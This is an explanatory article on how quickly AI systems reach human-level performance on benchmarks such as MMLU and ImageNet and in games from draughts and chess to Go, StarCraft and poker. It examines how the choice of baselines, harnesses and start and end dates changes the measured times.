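# How Fast AI Systems Master New Benchmarks and Games

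## What a benchmark is and what counts as mastering it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or software bugs to fix. Each benchmark represents a domain, or kind of task, such as recognising objects or understanding speech, and people follow the scores to learn how well machines do in that domain. Board games and video games have long served the same purpose.

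In many domains machines began far below people and later caught up, and many people believe that this takes less time with each new domain. They often illustrate the belief with a chart from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which has one curve for each of several well-known benchmarks, scaled so that all of them share one line for human performance. The newer curves reach the line much faster. Kiela and colleagues wrote that machines once needed decades to pass estimates of human performance and now routinely needed only a few years. Contextual AI published an updated version in 2023 and noted that scientists and journals, including *Science*, had used the original as a quick demonstration of accelerating progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has its own version, with eleven benchmarks and data from 2012 to 2025. People tend to overlook Kiela and colleagues' further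 point that systems above the human line still failed on simple examples, so the tests needed replacing.

The chart leads to four questions. How long did AI systems take to master each domain? How should we measure that time when we can choose different start and end points? Are the times really getting shorter? Why do AI systems master some domains much sooner than others?

### Where shared tests came from

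The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark used as the reference point for elevations (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In computing, buyers in the 1960s and 1970s used benchmarks to choose between machines by comparing how they ran standard programs, according to Raji, Bender and colleagues in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

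AI benchmarks date from the 1980s. Raji and colleagues credit Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with bringing a common framework to speech recognition and machine translation. Every competitor got the same public training data and attempted the same task, and a referee scored the results. Researchers who were used to new results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour. Most gains were small but visible to everyone.

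*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines benchmarks by their fixed data, tasks and measures of success. It contrasts them with Alan Turing's older proposal for judging machines, which tests whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. The outcome of Turing's test depends on a judge's impression.

### One test as an example

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is among the simplest modern benchmarks. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, many of them practice questions for real exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reprints a question about how glucose gets into a muscle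 cell; the correct option is a transporter protein called GLUT4. A system's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

A score needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the result of a simple method or of the systems that existed when the test came out. Blind guessing on MMLU gives 25%. Among the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question-and-answer sets, scored 48.9%. People can choose different baselines for the same test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, starts his history of MMLU from GPT-3, which he treats as the best language model of the day, although UnifiedQA scored five points higher in the original paper.

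The record score, or "state of the art", is the best result that any system has reached, so it can only rise. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the language model Gopher raised the record on MMLU to 60% in December 2021, which was already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. For OpenAI's later models, Lee lists MMLU scores of 86.4% (GPT-4), 88.7% (GPT-4o, in 2024) and 90.2% (GPT-4.1, in 2025).

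The maximum score on MMLU is 100%, but the ceiling, the highest score that the test allows in practice, is lower because some of the questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, two right answers, no right answer, or missing context. They found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked, and they estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test are faulty.

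So a system that knew everything would score about 93.5%, plus between one and two points if it guessed blindly on the faulty questions. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the most likely way to match a wrong answer key is to have seen it. Gema and colleagues found hints of this in professional law and formal logic, where models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. According to Lee, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough for the differences to be noise, and companies have stopped reporting the number. This is usually called saturation.

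### The harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. Separate software, called the harness (some writers call it a scaffold), turns each exam question into a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the output into a mark. The harness also includes the tools, memory and instructions the model gets, and sets the number of attempts.

A model's benchmark score can depend on the program used to run the test. In 2023, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, noticed that the language model LLaMA had a much lower score on the MMLU benchmark in their public ranking than in its developers' paper. They ran the same model on the same questions with three different evaluation programs and got 63.7%, 63.6% and 48.8%.

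The gap came from what each program counted as an answer. A language model's raw output is a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The original MMLU program, from the team that wrote the test, compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. Stanford's program, HELM, takes the likeliest token in the model's entire vocabulary, so a model gets no mark if that token is some stray word. The program behind the public ranking, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, which gave 48.8%. The choice of program also changed the order of the models. Falcon, a rival with 40 billion parameters, scored higher than the largest LLaMA under EleutherAI's program but lower under the other two. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed their program to match the original.

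Fifteen points is nearly the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher, which took over a year of research. Anyone who compares an old score from one harness with a new score from another can unknowingly report that much progress where there was none, or miss that much real progress.

Scores on multiple-choice tests have become less sensitive to prompts and settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that different prompts and settings moved one model between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and that this was within the noise for so short a test. The problem is now greater in tests where the system has to act. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair real faults in open-source software, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. There is no common standard for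 these choices yet. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Which humans?

"Human level" has to be measured against how well particular people did on the same tasks. MMLU has two such reference levels, and they are very far apart.

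Hendrycks and colleagues measured the lower figure by giving questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The workers got 34.5% right, not much better than guessing. The higher figure, 89.8%, is an estimate for experts, and no person or panel ever scored it. To produce it, Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how well a test-taker at the 95th percentile does on the real exams behind the questions (about 87% on the US medical licensing exams, for instance). Where they could find no such figure, they made what they call "an educated guess", and then they averaged the results. A year later the Gopher paper listed the same 89.8% as "average human expert performance", which is different from performance at the 95th percentile. Reference levels get relabelled like this when later papers repeat them, so it is worth checking the original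 paper.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a better way to set the human baseline. It would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. This would give a fair estimate of how ordinary educated adults perform, but not of how experts do. Experts are the more interesting comparison for a test like MMLU, whose questions people study for years to answer.

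Mastery means reaching a stated threshold, so the time it takes depends on which threshold is chosen. GPT-3 had already beaten the crowd workers' score on MMLU when the test came out, so the time to mastery by that standard is zero. By the expert estimate, it is between four and five years for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o fell about a point short in 2024, and GPT-4.1 passed the mark in 2025. Both figures are correct, so someone could quote either one as the time AI took to reach human level on MMLU, depending on whether they wanted to show that AI is fast or slow.

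### How a game differs from a test

A game has no answer key, so a system's score is the share of games it wins. That share is meaningful only if the opponent is named. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says games are attractive tests because winning is an unambiguous sign of success and the difficulty rises with the opponent's strength.

Chess and other games use Elo ratings to put many players on one scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected share of the points from their games is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give one half, a lead of 200 gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. The formula sets no maximum rating. Perfect play must impose a limit, but nobody knows what it is in chess or Go, and a program that has beaten every human can keep gaining rating points against other programs. MMLU scores can't exceed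 100%, so a system that has reached 93% has almost no room to improve.

Elo-style ratings have spread beyond games. On the website Arena, users see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In March 2026, the best models from the four leading companies had ratings between 1,481 and 1,503, according to Stanford HAI. Under the Elo formula, the highest-rated of the four would win about 53% of votes against the lowest-rated.

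Games also have a much better human reference level, because the world champion can play and nobody has to estimate how well an expert would do. But the champion is at the very top of the human range, whereas the human baseline on a test may come from crowd workers or an average of exam results. Comparisons between the years machines needed for chess and the months they needed for some language test therefore often involve different human standards, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up.

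### The kinds of system

The record covers machines that work in different ways. Search programs, which played the classic board games, look ahead through possible moves and replies and choose the move that leads to the best position they can find. Deep learning on labelled data adjusts the numerical weights of a many-layered neural network until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes one such set, the ImageNet benchmark, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. In reinforcement learning by self-play, a program plays many games against versions of itself and adjusts its weights to favour the choices that led to wins. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and can then attempt any task that someone can put into words. A reasoning model is a language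 model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's first, o1, came out in December 2024. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step.

The last three kinds build on one another, and they differ from the older kinds in that most of their learning happens before a new test appears, so timing their progress from the test's release leaves most of that learning out. A chess program's developers worked on chess, whereas GPT-3's developers did not work on MMLU, which did not exist yet. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately tested GPT-3 without training it for the exam, beyond including a few sample questions in the prompt.

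## When the clock starts and when it stops

Time to mastery is the calendar time from a stated start to a stated finish. People choose both points, usually after they know the results. For the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, defensible choices give times from two years to more than 22 years.

### Possible starts

The earliest possible starting point is the first program that attempted the task. Starting there counts the domain's whole history, including years when hardly anyone worked on it and computers were too slow to get far, so it suits measuring how long people took to solve a problem from scratch. But first attempts are often obscure, so their dates tend to be guesses.

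Starting the clock at the first program above beginner level leaves out the earlier years and measures only the time taken to cross the range of human ability. This is the useful figure for estimating how much notice skilled people will get once a machine has caught up with novices. But it can be calculated only if someone has compared programs with novices. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that set out to time several skills in this way, changed its aim partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts.

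A benchmark has an exact, public release date, and the scores that follow it are comparable with one another. But the date depends on when somebody thought to write the test, and machines may already be good at the task by then.

The fourth candidate is the first well-funded effort, since we learn little about how hard a task is from years in which nobody tried it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that 21 teams entered the yearly ImageNet contest in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013 alone and 36 in 2014. One could argue that the serious effort began in 2013, two years before the first claim of human-level scores. This starting point is easy to misuse because people remember the big effort that succeeded and forget the ones that failed, which makes the measured times too short.

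### Possible finishes

It makes sense to stop the clock when a system matches the average person at things most people can do, such as understanding speech, or a trained expert at specialised tasks. But experts vary in skill, so the expert score depends on which ones were tested. A champion's performance is a less disputable standard, but champions exist only where people compete.

The gap between an expert and a champion can be wide. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, stops the clock in December 2018, when AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. By October 2019, AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), which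 would still leave 200 of every 100,000 players ahead of it. Playing conditions matter too. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more precisely than any human can, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right.

Saturation needs no human data at all. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They take the scores of the best five models, s₁ to s₅, and compute

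R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and then a saturation index of exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the gap between first and fifth. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate SE as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. SE is then about 4.4 points, R is about 0.45 and the index is about 0.8, which they class as high. Five models stuck together at 30% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it. As a finish line, saturation measures how long a test stays useful. Models can pass the human level and still be easy to tell apart.

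The latest point at which the clock can stop is a proof of perfect play, which is possible only in games. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the University of Alberta had a better-than-average program in 1997. Its program Polaris, developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals, and in January 2015 its program Cepheus "solved" the game, meaning that no opponent could expect to beat it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* stops the clock at Cepheus and counts 18 years from above average to superhuman. Stopping it at the win over the professionals would give about ten. The extra years reflect the size of the game and the computing needed to work through it, not how well people play.

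### AI Impacts' three stages

AI Impacts, a research project on the history and speed of AI progress, divides progress in each domain into three stages: from the first attempt to beginner level, from beginner to the best human level, and from there to the best current system. It estimates that the middle stage, the human performance range, lasted around 50 years for chess, over 30 for Go, about 20 for StarCraft and 3 for ImageNet.

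Some of these dates are uncertain. The estimate of about zero years for the first stage in StarCraft rests on Korzekwa's belief that people could write a program to beat a novice as soon as the game came out in 1998. He bases this on private discussion with people who write such programs. ImageNet is an outlier because, if the figures are right, machines crossed the human range there at least ten times as fast as in Go.

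### ImageNet step by step

The ImageNet contest used photographs from the internet, each with one official label out of 1,000. A system got five guesses per photograph, and its error was the share of photographs where no guess matched the label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the best results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the best results for 2015 and 2017. The right-hand column shows the human results that machines passed.

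| Date | Best error | Human error it was the first to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none |
| 2011 | 25.8% | weakest of five untrained volunteers, 26% |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) | median volunteer, 19% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | annotator with 100 practice images, 12.0% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | best volunteer, 11% |
| February 2015 | 4.94% | annotator with 500 practice images, 5.1% |
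| 2015 contest | 3.57% | none |
| 2017 contest | 2.25% | two annotators combined, 2.4% |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) divides this record into three stages. The first took over 14 years and ended in 2012, when the network AlexNet became the first entry to beat an untrained human. AI Impacts did not know when the first image classifier appeared, so it counted from LeNet, a 1998 neural network best known for reading handwritten digits. The second stage took 3 years, from 2012 to 2015, when machine error fell below 5.1%. The third had lasted more than 5 years by 2020, and systems were still improving when the page came out.

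The "untrained human" level comes from five people, staff and a few friends, who did the task with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AI Impacts acknowledges that this wasn't a random sample. The 2011 winner narrowly beat the weakest of the five, but no contest entry beat the strongest until 2014, so the middle stage took one, three or four years, depending on which volunteer counts as the beginner.

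### Where the 5.1% came from

The trained human is one person, Andrej Karpathy, who shared an office at Stanford with the contest's organisers. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the web page he built for labelling, which showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. He considered using crowd workers and then paid undergraduates before asking his labmates to label images. They kept missing categories, and their error was still 13–15% after he cut the list to about 100, so he decided to do the labelling himself. He practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute. His error was 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%.

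Five months later, Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They believed this was the first published case of a machine surpassing humans on this task, but added that it didn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Even the narrow claim is shaky, because the machine's lead was only 0.16 percentage points. The human error rate of 5.1% came from about 77 mistakes on 1,500 images, so sampling noise alone gives it a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way.

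The 5.1% also depends on practice and effort. Karpathy attributes 37% of his mistakes to fine distinctions, such as those between the contest's 120 or so dog breeds, and 24% to not realising that a category was on the list. More practice would have helped with both. In an update of February 2015 he wrote that "human accuracy is not a point", because people can trade effort for accuracy, and he guessed that a team of dedicated experts might get down to 3%. The 2.4% in the table is a rougher estimate of the same kind. Russakovsky and colleagues took the 204 images both annotators had labelled and counted an image as correct if either got it right, which in effect gives the humans ten guesses.

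Later writers have relabelled the figure, much as they did with MMLU's expert estimate. It is Karpathy's score after 500 practice images, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats it as average human performance, and AI Impacts uses it as the threshold for the "superhuman" level.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) provided a better measurement. Five people, all co-authors, trained for two months and were tested on 3,000 images. The study also dropped the five-guess rule, under which a system that saw a turtle could be sure of a mark by naming all five kinds of turtle on the list. Each person or machine gave one answer per image, which counted if it matched any label that reviewers had accepted. The people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. All five people were 3 to 9 percentage points better than the systems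 of early 2015, and only the newest networks were comparable with the best person. By this standard, machines reached the level of a trained human in 2020, so the middle stage took eight years instead of three. Even then, the best person identified over 99% of inanimate objects correctly, compared with 95% for the best network.

*When does dough become a bagel?* found that the best models have since passed 97% on this kind of scoring, and that nearly half of their answers still marked wrong were correct.

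The labels are also poor. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images, a separate set from the contest's test images, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show none. The 2017 winner still matched all but 2.25% of labels this bad. This must be partly because a system gets five guesses, so it can name both the pier and the bridge. Networks probably also learn the labellers' habits from the training images. Consistent with this, Shankar and colleagues found that every network lost 5 to 8 points on a fresh set of photographs collected in nearly the same way, whereas the people's scores moved by a point at most.

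### One record, many clocks

Here is what the ImageNet record gives under different rules.

| Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, standing in for the first attempt (1998) | Best labeller in Shankar and colleagues (2020) | over 22 |
| LeNet (1998) | Karpathy's 5.1% (2015) | over 17 |
| First contest (2010) | Best labeller in Shankar and colleagues (2020) | 10 |
| First contest (2010) | Organisers retire the classification contest (2017) | 7 |
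| First contest (2010) | Karpathy's 5.1% (2015) | 5 |
| First contest (2010) | Second annotator's 12.0% (2013) | 3 |
| First entry above the median volunteer (2012) | Karpathy's 5.1% (2015) | 3 |
| First year with more than 20 teams (2013) | Karpathy's 5.1% (2015) | 2 |

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses another version, with beginner level at about twice the human error and superhuman level at half the human error, so the stages run from 2010 to 2013, 2015 and 2017. A comparison between domains is misleading if it uses the top row for one and the bottom row for the other.

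Most charts of benchmark progress start at the test's release, so they leave out progress made before it. On ImageNet, five blind guesses among 1,000 categories would include the right one 0.5% of the time. The winner of the first contest, in 2010, was right 71.8% of the time, and Karpathy, a trained human, scored 94.9%. In percentage points, the field had covered three quarters of the distance from guessing to the trained human before the contest produced its first result. That overstates the progress a little, because the last points are the hardest. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the field had covered about two fifths of the distance. Researchers had made this progress on other collections of images, such as those of the Pascal VOC contest, which began in 2005. A test that appears even later in its domain's history can have a time to mastery of zero, as MMLU does if mastery means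 matching the crowd workers' score.

### Calendar time, training time and experience

People often confuse the calendar time a field needs with the training time of one system, or with the amount of experience that system needs. In chess, the field took around 50 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, while DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for only hours, during which it played millions of games against itself.

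Training time depends heavily on hardware. A developer who doubles the number of chips can cut it by up to half without any new ideas. Training time also excludes the years people spent inventing the method, so a training run of a few hours doesn't mean that AI will master the next domain as quickly.

Experience is the fairest of the three for comparing how efficiently machines and people learn, and on ImageNet the machines were clearly less efficient. Karpathy practised on 500 images, though he could also consult the example pictures, while the contest's training set had 1.2 million, 2,400 times as many. The best network in Shankar and colleagues had trained on a billion Instagram images, over 300,000 times as many as the human participants' 3,000. Machines closed the gap in accuracy between 2015 and 2020, even as the difference in data grew. These ratios overstate how efficiently people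 learn, because the participants already had decades of visual experience and needed the practice mainly to learn the list of categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a 2011 experiment that gave people and a program the same number of examples. The people made 13.7% errors and the program 50%, which is no better than chance if, as the description suggests, there were two categories.

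For a forecast of when machines will be able to do something, calendar time is the relevant quantity.

### A checklist

Anyone who states a time to mastery should be able to do the following:

- Name the task as the test defines it ("one of 1,000 labels, five guesses"), since "vision" is too broad.
- Give the event that starts the clock as well as its date, and write "over" or "about" if the date is a guess.
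- Report how well machines already did at the start.
- Identify the humans behind the finish line: how many there were, how much they practised and under what rules.
- Check that the machine's lead is larger than the sampling error in both scores.
- State the machine's conditions, including extra data, number of attempts and, in a game, speed of control.
- Specify whether the figure is calendar time, training time or amount of experience.
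- Apply the same start and finish to every domain in a comparison, and list the domains that haven't finished yet.

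## How long games took, from draughts to StarCraft and after

Progress is easier to time in games than in most domains because matches have dates and recorded results. AI Impacts estimates that AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to top human level at draughts, about 50 at chess, over 30 at Go and about 21 at StarCraft. All four start dates involve some guesswork, and only Go has an end date that is hard to dispute.

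### Draughts, chess and Go

Christopher Strachey of Britain's National Physical Laboratory wrote the first draughts (checkers) program, which ran in July 1951. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in February 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to about that time, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after shareholders saw the program. The price rise is weak evidence of how well it played. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, a strong local player whom IBM billed as one of the country's foremost. Nealey won his first state title four years later.

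The period ends in 1994, when Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title. The climb from beginner level therefore took about 38 years, or at least 33 if Samuel's program reached that level later than it seems. Chinook never won a match against Tinsley, but he was far better than any other player, so Chinook may have passed the second-best human some years earlier. AI Impacts took most of these dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies there and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

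The first complete chess program dates from around 1957 and seems to have played like a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives it an Elo rating of about 800, based on a chart that cites no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950, years before the first complete program.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives 40 years if the count ends there. But a program can win a six-game match without being the stronger player, so AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date. By then the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* concludes that programs overtook the best human a year earlier, with Shredder 9. Computers and people are rated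 on separate lists, so Rybka's 51-point lead is weak evidence that it was stronger.

The ratings also suggest that chess programs' progress did not accelerate after 1984. The best program gained about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the leader stood at 3558. The gain from 1957 to 1984 was about 31 points a year, but the 1957 rating is uncertain. The blogger srconstantin, who looked at the same Swedish data in 2017, also found roughly linear progress, apart from a jump in 2008 that came from faster hardware. Under the Elo formula, the 2020 leader would score about 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, the highest any human has reached.

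Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 for his thesis. Nobody seems to know how well it played. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs reached beginner level before 1987. The estimate relies on informed guesses, some by the developer of a successful Go program, because early programs did not enter rated tournaments. Go took 49 years, the same as chess, if Zobrist's program could already beat beginners, but 30 years if programs reached that level only in 1987.

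DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Because three games is a small sample, Grace also compares the May version with a new one from October 2017, which beat it in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have been at least his equal. Even after Go programs had become stronger than every human, people could still beat them by exploiting their weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He used a trick that other researchers had found by training a program to look for such weaknesses.

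### The other games

Backgammon programs matched the best human players early, but the date is hard to fix because the dice add luck to the results. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1, and Berliner admitted that it had been lucky. The evidence is better for IBM's TD-Gammon, from 1992. It learned by playing against itself, and in a 40-game series it finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

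In Othello, a program beat the reigning world champion in a single game in 1980. Logistello won decisively in 1997, beating the champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0. The Scrabble program Quackle beat David Boys, a former world champion, 3–2 in 2006, a thin margin in a game where players draw their letters at random. Shogi, or Japanese chess, took until 2017, when the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, the holder of one of the game's main titles, in both games of their match.

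Poker needs different methods because players can't see each other's cards. In January 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, enough hands that luck is an unlikely explanation. Pluribus, from the same group, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. In 2019 OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, and won 99.4% of its games against the public. But OpenAI had simplified some rules and limited both sides to a subset of the heroes. Unlike human players, OpenAI Five did not have to move a camera to see different parts of the map, and it relied on hand-written code for some tasks. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a paper from OpenAI's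 rival DeepMind, lists these limits fairly.

Strong results in Stratego and Diplomacy came later. In Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on a website in 2022. This put it among the site's top three players but did not show that it was the best. In 2025, another team reported that its program was far better than the best humans after a training run that cost a few thousand dollars. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, exchanging messages with people who did not know it was a program. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, which made it a good player but some way short of a champion.

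The table compares the games. Size means the approximate number of possible positions unless the cell gives another measure. A dash means that no reliable date or figure exists or that the measure does not apply to the game.

| Game | First program | Beginner level | Top human level | Size | Hidden information | Method at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1970s | – | about 1993 | 10^20 | no, but dice | neural network, self-play |
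| Draughts | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | 10^20 | no | search, hand-built scoring |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 1997 (match), 2005 or 2006 (ratings) | 10^47 | no | search, hand-built scoring |
| Othello | 1970s | – | 1997 | 10^28 | no | search, scoring fitted to game records |
| Scrabble | 1970s | – | 2006 | – | yes | word list, simulated play |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | 10^170 | no | neural networks, human games, self-play, search |
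| Shogi | 1970s | – | 2017 | 10^71 | no | search, scoring fitted to game records |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | – | – | 2017 | 10^161 decision points | yes | self-play, search |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 1998 | 2018 (one professional) | 10^26 choices per step | yes | neural networks, human games, self-play |
| Dota 2 | – | – | 2019 (reduced game) | – | yes | neural networks, self-play |
| Atari (57 games) | – | – | 2020 (a professional tester's level) | – | varies | neural networks, reinforcement learning |
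| Stratego | – | – | 2025 | 10^115 | yes | neural networks, self-play, search |
| Diplomacy | – | – | not shown; top 10% in 2022 | – | other players' plans | language model, self-play, search |

The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how long AI takes to master it. Backgammon and draughts have about the same number of positions, as do no-limit poker and Go, but shogi took as long as Go to master despite having about 10^99 times fewer positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives a better explanation for why Go took so long: researchers never found good rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn to do it from data.

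### Do the intervals shrink?

Using 1997 for chess and leaving out Diplomacy, where Cicero did not reach the top, the gaps between AI reaching the top in one game and the next are 1, 3, 0, 9, 11, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5 years. The gaps do not get steadily shorter. AI reached the top in several games in the 1990s, then only in Scrabble until 2017, and then in another group of games from 2017 to 2020. These dates also depend on which games researchers chose to work on. DeepMind, for example, picked StarCraft because it was popular and hard.

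The times from beginner to top human level look more like a speed-up, but a later start leaves fewer years to count: 38 years from 1956, 49 from 1957, 30 or more for Go and about 21 for StarCraft. A game released in 2015 in which AI reached top human level in 2019 would have taken four years at most, however hard it was. AI reached that level in Go and StarCraft within 19 months, using closely related methods from the same company, and much of the difference between their times is due to StarCraft not being available to play before 1998.

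What changed between the two bursts was the amount of work each new game needed.

### From one program per game to one method for many

Traditional chess programs have a lot of chess knowledge built in. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, evaluates a position. Its score is a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as the remaining pieces, the king's safety and the pawn structure, and the developers tuned the weights partly by hand. Stockfish also looks ahead through millions of lines of play, skipping those it can prove are worse than one it has already found. Little of this carries over to Go, which has no king or pawns.

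DeepMind removed the game-specific parts in stages. AlphaGo used a neural network that first learned to predict human experts' moves and then guided Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method that concentrates on the lines of play that seem most promising. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. According to the chess site ChessBase, it took three days to become stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had needed over a year to reach its level. The site also reports that AlphaGo Zero used 4 specialised processors instead of 48.

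AlphaZero, later the same year, applied almost the same procedure to chess, shogi and Go:

1. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network thinks likely and that have led to good forecasts. How often it visits each move gives a second set of probabilities (π), usually better than the first.
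3. The program picks its moves from π, playing both sides until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights (θ) to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. The second pulls the network's probabilities towards those that came out of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

The cycle then repeats with the improved network. The search improves on the network's first guess, and training moves the network's later guesses closer to the search result.

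AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change how it plays. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so Silver and colleagues dropped the technique. They also had to allow for draws. They used the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. Each game still had its own network, trained to play only that game.

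AlphaZero won 28 chess games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, the shogi champion program, and in Go it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Critics of the chess result objected to the fixed minute per move and to the small memory Stockfish had for storing positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, called these early results preliminary. In a fuller match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

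### What AlphaZero's four hours leave out

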